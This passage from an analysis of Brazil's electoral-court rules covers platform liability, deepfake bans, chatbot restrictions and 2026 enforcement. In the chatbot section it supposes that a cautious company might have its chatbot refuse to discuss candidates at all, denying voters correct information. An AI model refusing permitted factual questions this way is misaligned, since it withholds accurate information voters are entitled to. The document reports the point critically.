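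The exception also preserves Article 57-B §4, a specific provision of electoral legislation. The law presumes a platform at fault when a fraudster pays it to promote a fake investment scheme, but when a campaign pays it to promote a false video about voting machines, Article 57-B §4 still makes liability for the damage depend on a court order. Boselli and colleagues point out that the STF's objection to Article 19, that it protected democracy too weakly, applies at least as well to the campaign video. However, the STF did not rule on Article 57-B §4.

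In March 2026 the TSE exempted four kinds of boosted content from the matching paragraph in its own rules. The exemptions make sense as policy, but they raise the original legal objection again in its clearest form, because the statute contains no such exemptions.

### What Congress had before it

The Fake News Bill, PL 2630, might have settled these questions. Alessandro Vieira, a senator from Sergipe, introduced it in May 2020, and the Senate passed it on 30 June by 44 votes to 32. That version dealt mostly with fake and automated accounts, mass messaging and advertising transparency. In the Chamber of Deputies, the rapporteur, Orlando Silva, broadened it into a general bill on platforms.

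The Chamber voted 238 to 192 to fast-track the bill on 25 April 2023. A week later Silva, lacking the votes to pass it, asked to withdraw it from the agenda, and the Chamber's speaker, Arthur Lira, agreed. When the TSE adopted its resolution in February 2024, the bill had been stalled for almost ten months. In April, Lira gave up on Silva's text and announced a working group to write another. He set up the group in June with 20 deputies and a 90-day term, but it did not lead to a law. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression still described PL 2630 as under debate in late 2025, and the STF renewed its call for legislation in June 2026.

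Like Article 9-D, Silva's text of April 2023 would have given platforms a duty of care and required them to assess the risks of their services, including risks to elections, and report on what they did about them. But the bill covered only services with more than ten million monthly users in Brazil, while Article 9-D applies to providers of every size. Unlike the TSE's version, the bill also included outside audits, fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's Brazilian revenue, and a right for users to learn why a platform had removed their posts and to appeal.

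The TSE went further than the bill on liability for unpaid content. Silva proposed joint liability for unpaid posts only if a platform breached its duty of care while a "security protocol" was in force. This was an emergency regime of up to 30 days that the authorities would declare in response to a particular risk. Article 9-E applies throughout every election period without a declaration. The bill was stricter on paid content. It would have made platforms jointly liable for harm from material they were paid to distribute, without the order that Article 57-B §4 requires.

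### A gap or a decision

Fachin dealt briefly with the pending bills in ADI 7261, reasoning that Congress had not yet voted on them, so the electoral courts had to protect elections with the rules in force. Justice Dias Toffoli reasoned similarly in the case on Article 19, blaming the weak protection of rights online on Congress's failure to act and on outdated legislation (Correio Braziliense, 2025). In *O entendimento do STF sobre os Temas 533 e 987*, Cortez and Pilati (2026) defend the STF, arguing that it responded to this failure without taking the legislature's place.

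That defence is harder to apply to the TSE. The STF can hold that a statute falls short of the Constitution and set interim rules until Congress acts, while the TSE's power to issue resolutions is for carrying out statutes. The TSE adopted its rules in February 2024, 16 months before the STF found any constitutional fault in Article 19.

Mendonça took the opposing view in his partial dissent. He warned that the TSE could make PL 2630 largely unnecessary if it used its full discretion over false news, and argued that rules this broad belong primarily to Congress. Instituto Sivis went further and described the bill as rejected, but the deputies never voted it down. The Senate had passed one version, and the Chamber had voted to fast-track another. The deputies may have failed to vote on the bill because of opposition to platform liability or, equally, because of disputes over other parts of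 a long bill.

The critics can still rely on the existing statutes, which stayed in force when the bill stalled, whether or not Congress decided anything in 2023. Those statutes were clear on liability. Congress made it depend on a court order in 2014 and chose the same rule for boosted campaign content in 2017. Neither law specified how platforms should prevent electoral falsehoods or what they should do about unlabelled AI material before a judge became involved. The case for the TSE's authority is strongest for Articles 9-B and 9-D, which filled that gap, and weaker for Article 9-E, which replaced the liability rule Congress had already set.

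## How the duties worked in 2024 and were changed for 2026

The platform duties first applied in the municipal elections of October 2024. No known ruling from those elections, or from the general election of October 2026, holds a platform jointly liable under Article 9-E. Brazil has 27 regional electoral courts and more than two thousand local ones, so a ruling in a small town could easily go unreported. But if a judge had made a large platform pay for a user's post without a prior order, the platform would very probably have appealed, and the appeal would have drawn attention.

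The Fortaleza deepfake case, which the TSE decided in 2026, concerned penalties for the people who posted the content, not for the platform that carried it. The rules make it easier to pursue those who post deepfakes than to pursue platforms, because they spell out what a candidate can lose over a deepfake, whereas Article 9-E names no fine or procedure. A campaign with a few weeks to go also gains more from getting a clip removed than from suing a platform for damages.

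### What is known about 2024

The courts seem to have decided few deepfake cases in 2024. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports a count by the legal database Jusbrasil and an elections observatory at IDP, a university in Brasília. They found 403 electoral-court decisions on deepfakes since 2020, with a 356 per cent rise in 2026. If that rise is measured against 2024, or against all the earlier years together, the courts issued at most about 72 such decisions in 2024, when more than 5,500 municipalities voted. Deepfakes were certainly used more widely than that, since most clips never lead to a lawsuit and voluntary removals by platforms produce no ruling.

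Removal orders are harder to count. The public repository of TSE decisions under Article 9-G should have made a count possible, but Boselli and colleagues found that in 2024 it was incomplete, hard to understand and of limited use to the public.

Google responded to the new rules by announcing in April 2024 that it would stop accepting political advertising in Brazil from May. Article 27-A of the amended rules requires anyone who sells political boosting to keep a public archive of the advertisements, with their cost and audience, and defines political content broadly enough to include advertisements about bills in Congress. Meta continued to sell political advertising. Google's decision was therefore a reaction to the transparency duties, and is weak evidence about the effects of joint liability.

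The harshest measure against a platform that season came from the STF, outside the TSE's rules. On 30 August, Moraes suspended X throughout Brazil after it disobeyed court orders and failed to appoint a legal representative. The service returned on 8 October, two days after the first round.

### The 2026 resolution

In December 2025 Cármen Lúcia, as president of the TSE, put Nunes Marques in charge of revising the rules for the 2026 general elections. The court received 326 suggestions on propaganda, held a hearing on 4 February and approved his text unanimously on 2 March, according to the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026). Mendonça, who had argued at the STF that rules this broad were a matter for Congress, voted for it. Nunes Marques told his colleagues that the changes were not meant to threaten and punish, but they expanded the list of risk cases in Article 9-E from five to seven and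 widened one of the original five.

Item V now covers synthetic content that breaks any of the resolution's bans, as well as synthetic content without a label. A platform can now be jointly liable if it leaves up the labelled deepfake of the dead mayor from the earlier example.

Item V also covers a new ban on publishing, reposting or boosting new synthetic content that uses the image, voice or statements of a candidate or public figure, even if the content is labeled. The ban runs from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it. Boselli and colleagues presume that the court wanted to prevent a repeat of the 2025 Buenos Aires city election. Hours before that vote, a fake video showed former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's candidate had withdrawn.

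Under the 2024 rules, a platform could wait for an order giving the address of each copy before removing it. Item VI now requires a platform to take down identical or substantially equivalent posts immediately, without a new order, once it knows that an electoral court has ordered the original content removed. Any electoral judge can issue the first order and may have other platforms notified so that they act preventively. One ruling against a video on Instagram could thus create work for every large video service in the country. The item covers posts that reproduce the content "in whole or in part" and makes no exception for journalism, so read literally it includes a fact-checker's video that shows ten seconds of the falsehood to refute it.

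Item VII adds political violence against women. Boselli and colleagues welcomed it but wanted it to cover attacks on LGBT candidates too, citing the death threats against Erika Hilton, a Black trans politician. Item IV already covers homophobia and other hateful speech, so the omission matters less for platform liability.

Platforms must also give candidates and parties a dedicated channel for reporting breaches of Article 9-E. A complaint made there records when the platform learned of the content, which would help a court that treats liability as starting when the platform is notified.

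### Chatbots and the burden of proof

The new Article 28 §1-C is the first provision in the rules for companies whose AI systems answer voters' questions. Even if a user asks, such a system may not rank, recommend or prioritise candidates or parties, express an electoral preference, or favour or disfavour anyone "directly or indirectly". The article also bars providers from creating sexual or nude images of candidates, or campaign advertising that amounts to political violence against women. Boselli and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the research group Aláfia Lab in which 9.7 per cent of Brazilians said they used AI chatbots as a source of information.

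The ban on recommending a vote is clear enough, but the ban on indirect disfavour is not. If a voter asks which candidates have criminal convictions, an accurate answer hurts the candidates who have them. A cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to discuss candidates at all, which would deny voters correct information as well as advice. The paragraph itself sets no penalty for the provider.

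In a case over synthetic content, the person who complains must normally prove that a clip breaks the rules. Article 9-I now allows the judge to reverse this burden, giving reasons, if the technical difficulty of proving manipulation makes it excessive. The other side must then show how AI was used, at which stages of production, and that the information is true.

Boselli and colleagues warn that a campaign could use the reversed burden of proof against authentic material. Someone who films a rival on a phone has no technical log proving that the video is real, and someone who shares another person's clip may know nothing about its origin. Software for detecting AI content still makes many mistakes. The article also covers cases under Articles 9-D and 9-E, where the defendant may be a platform, which is even less likely to know how a user's video was made. Judges can reduce the risk by reversing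 the burden only rarely, and another new article lets courts bring in digital forensics experts from universities.

### Boosted content and the right to appeal

As before, a platform is generally liable for boosted content only if it disobeys a court order. The TSE has now made four exceptions in its own rules:

- false or technically unproven claims that discredit the electronic voting system;
- incitement to crimes against the democratic state;
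- posts that encourage the overthrow of the constitutional order;
- political violence against women.

In these cases the platform must remove the content without waiting for a judge, tell the user why and allow an appeal. The user can also ask a court to restore the post by showing that it was lawful. Boselli and colleagues call these safeguards pioneering in electoral rules but very narrow, because the duty to explain a removal applies only to the four kinds of boosted content. Only candidates, parties and their alliances may pay to boost campaign content, so campaigns are best placed to use the new right. A voter whose unpaid post is removed under Article 9-E has no equivalent right under the resolution.

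The exceptions also do not resolve the conflict between Article 28 §4 and Article 9-E. Suppose a campaign pays to boost the unlabelled AI video of a future hospital. Item V makes the platform liable if it does not remove the video immediately, but the video fits none of the four exceptions, so Article 28 §4 still requires an order. Boselli and colleagues asked the TSE to state urgently which rule prevails.

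They also found that the revision had left the meaning of "immediate" unsettled, and that item VI made it less clear. Item VI expressly states that no new order is needed, so a platform could argue that the other six risk cases, which lack those words, do require one. That is a reasonable reading of the text but probably wrong, because item VI starts from an earlier order and so has to address whether a new one is needed.

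Article 9-E requires platforms to make accounts unavailable in the risk cases, whoever owns them, but the new Article 38-A §2 lets platforms delete accounts on their own initiative only if they are fake or automated. If a real person keeps posting threats against electoral judges, a platform might therefore be liable for leaving the account up and in breach for deleting it. Boselli and colleagues suggest that making an account unavailable may mean suspending it temporarily, while deleting it is permanent, in which case the platform could safely suspend the account.

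The TSE also did not settle what counts as a deepfake. Read literally, the ban covers any synthetic voice or image of a person, even an obvious fake, but some would apply it only to clips that look authentic. Whether satire is lawful depends on which reading applies. The question now matters more for voters because the article protecting their freedom of expression has a corrected cross-reference to Article 9-C, which contains the deepfake ban. If courts take that reference to include the ban, the voter who made two candidates sing about potholes is in a weaker position than in 2024.

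### The compliance plans

Article 125-B requires platforms to write plans showing how they will comply, with indicators the court can measure. In March, Boselli and colleagues saw two weaknesses: the duty seemed to bind only companies that sell political boosting, and nothing guaranteed the plans would be public.

Nunes Marques, by then president of the court, addressed both in Portaria nº 463, an order he signed on 27 July and the TSE (2026) published three days later. It covers services that carry political content from third parties, messaging services with public channels or open groups, and services that let users generate synthetic content with AI. Covered services must file a plan if they, alone or together with their corporate group, have more than five million monthly users in Brazil, which is half the threshold in PL 2630. This applies whether or not they sell political advertising.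 The TSE may ask influential smaller services for a simplified plan.

Companies may restrict access to technical details and trade secrets, but not to an entire measure. The public must be able to see what the measure does, which duty it serves and an overall result.

Much of the order specifies what Article 9-D had left unspecified. The impact assessment must now rate each risk by probability, severity and reach. For removals without a court order, a company must explain its criteria for each kind of risk, how it detects content and makes decisions, and how it measures false positives (lawful posts wrongly caught). AI providers must describe their safeguards against vote recommendations and sexual images of candidates, and how they stop users from bypassing them. They must also test those safeguards before and during the campaign.

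Under the order, expected results are not fixed targets for removing content, nor guarantees about matters outside a company's reasonable control. This weakens Ferreira's reading of the duty of care as an obligation of result. The order also describes platforms as taking down "content and accounts" on their own initiative and without a prior court order. This wording resembles Article 9-E, although the order cites Articles 9-D and 28 at that point. It suggests how the court's president understood the rules, but a judge deciding a damages claim need not follow it.

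Companies had only 17 days after publication, until 16 August, when the campaign opened. The first round was seven weeks after that deadline, and if the TSE asked for changes, a company had at least ten working days to respond. MidiaNews' *TSE aperta fiscalização de big techs; tempo e equipe são gargalos* (2026), a Folha de S.Paulo report, noted that corrections might come too late to matter. The TSE did not tell the newspaper how many people would review the plans. Boselli told the newspaper that full compliance might not be possible in that election.

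A company that filed nothing could be publicly listed as a defaulter, sent direct demands for data and barred from selling political boosting. The bar on sales was the main sanction, but as MidiaNews explained, it could hurt Meta and hardly anyone else, since few platforms still sold such advertising. A company that filed on time received provisional accreditation, but even an approved plan does not protect a company from liability for breaking electoral law.

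*Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* (Mendes, 2026) reports that eleven platforms filed plans. The plans mentioned labels for AI content and ways to keep chatbots from recommending how to vote.

### The October 2026 elections

The TSE first tried cooperation, signing partnerships with platforms in July. In the TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026), Nunes Marques called for a clear division of responsibilities between the court and the companies.

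On 18 August 2026, two days into the campaign, Nunes Marques called the justices to a closed meeting to work out how the court would treat deepfakes, according to Richter's *TSE debate combate a deepfake nas eleições* (2026). On 1 September the court took up a test case about a video by the Liberal Party (PL) that used former president Jair Bolsonaro's voice. The justices were expected to keep the ban on deepfakes even for labelled material, according to Correio do Povo's *TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais*. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, including some about simulated endorsements and invented polls. Four weeks later, Archegas's *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (2026) still described novel interpretations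 and difficulties in how the courts applied the AI rules.

Campaign material often ignored those rules. VigIA, a project of the fact-checking agency Lupa, examined 920 items made with AI during the election period and classed 554 of them, or 60 per cent, as deepfakes. *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026), published by Jornal de Brasília two days before the first round, reported that most of the posts lacked the required label. A monitoring project tends to find the kind of material it looks for, so the 60 per cent may not hold for AI content in general. But the count shows that plenty of apparently unlawful material got past both campaigns and platforms.

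On 10 November, the TSE fined Meta R$7.5 million in a case brought by the coalition behind President Lula's re-election campaign (JC, *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, 2026). The coalition had accused Meta of selectively restricting the reach of posts by the campaign and its allies. It also complained about the handling of its advertisements, a network of allegedly fake profiles, the labelling of synthetic content and Meta's AI tool.

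During the campaign, the court issued 17 orders for Meta to carry out by the end of the runoff, with a daily fine for disobedience. *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão sobre eleições* (Maia, 2026) reports that the justices found the company missed deadlines and supplied incomplete and opaque information. In the headnote of *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (2026), the TSE places the case under Article 9-D and calls the fine coercive, meaning it enforces the court's orders and does not compensate anyone for harm.

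So the duty of care can be enforced, although Article 9-D sets no penalty of its own. But the court still followed the old sequence, in which a judge gives an order, the platform disobeys and the court fines it. The headnote also shows that such a case is hard to bring, because the procedure is summary and doesn't allow for expert evidence. Complainants must already have their proof when they file, and when the complaint is about how an algorithm distributes posts, the company holds most of that proof.

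### Do the rules make platforms delete lawful speech?

The main objection to Article 9-E is that it restores the incentive to delete lawful posts, which the court-order rule had removed. Vague categories and an "immediate" deadline strengthen that incentive. For example, a voter might post a real photograph of a broken voting machine and write that the machines in her town failed all morning, when perhaps only one did. A moderator might need hours to find out, and it is unclear whether the post is "gravely decontextualised". Deleting it is the safe choice for the platform, even though voters have good reason to want to hear about broken machines.

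Defenders can reply with Fachin's point that a falsehood does damage until someone removes it. They can add that an author can go to court to restore a deleted post, but a voter who missed the election because of a false date can't get that vote back. This is persuasive for plain falsehoods about how to vote, but less so for disputed claims, because a post restored after the election is of little use to its author either.

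There is little evidence for or against the claim that the TSE's rules led platforms to delete lawful posts, and no known study counts such deletions. Google's withdrawal shows that a company will give up lawful political content to avoid a regulatory burden, but the burden in that case was keeping an advertising archive. Lupa's figures are evidence against over-deletion, since platforms that deleted anything doubtful would be unlikely to have left so many unlabelled deepfakes online. However, a platform can miss many deepfakes and still wrongly delete many ordinary posts. The absence of known rulings under Article 9-E should also weaken the incentive to delete, though company lawyers may worry as much about possible rulings as about past ones.

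The first real figures may come from the companies' reports on how they carried out their compliance plans, due by 19 December 2026. The reports must include the volume of content each company moderated on its own initiative and the results of the indicators it chose for false positives. The order accepts qualitative indicators where exact measurement is not technically possible, so some companies may describe their errors without counting them.
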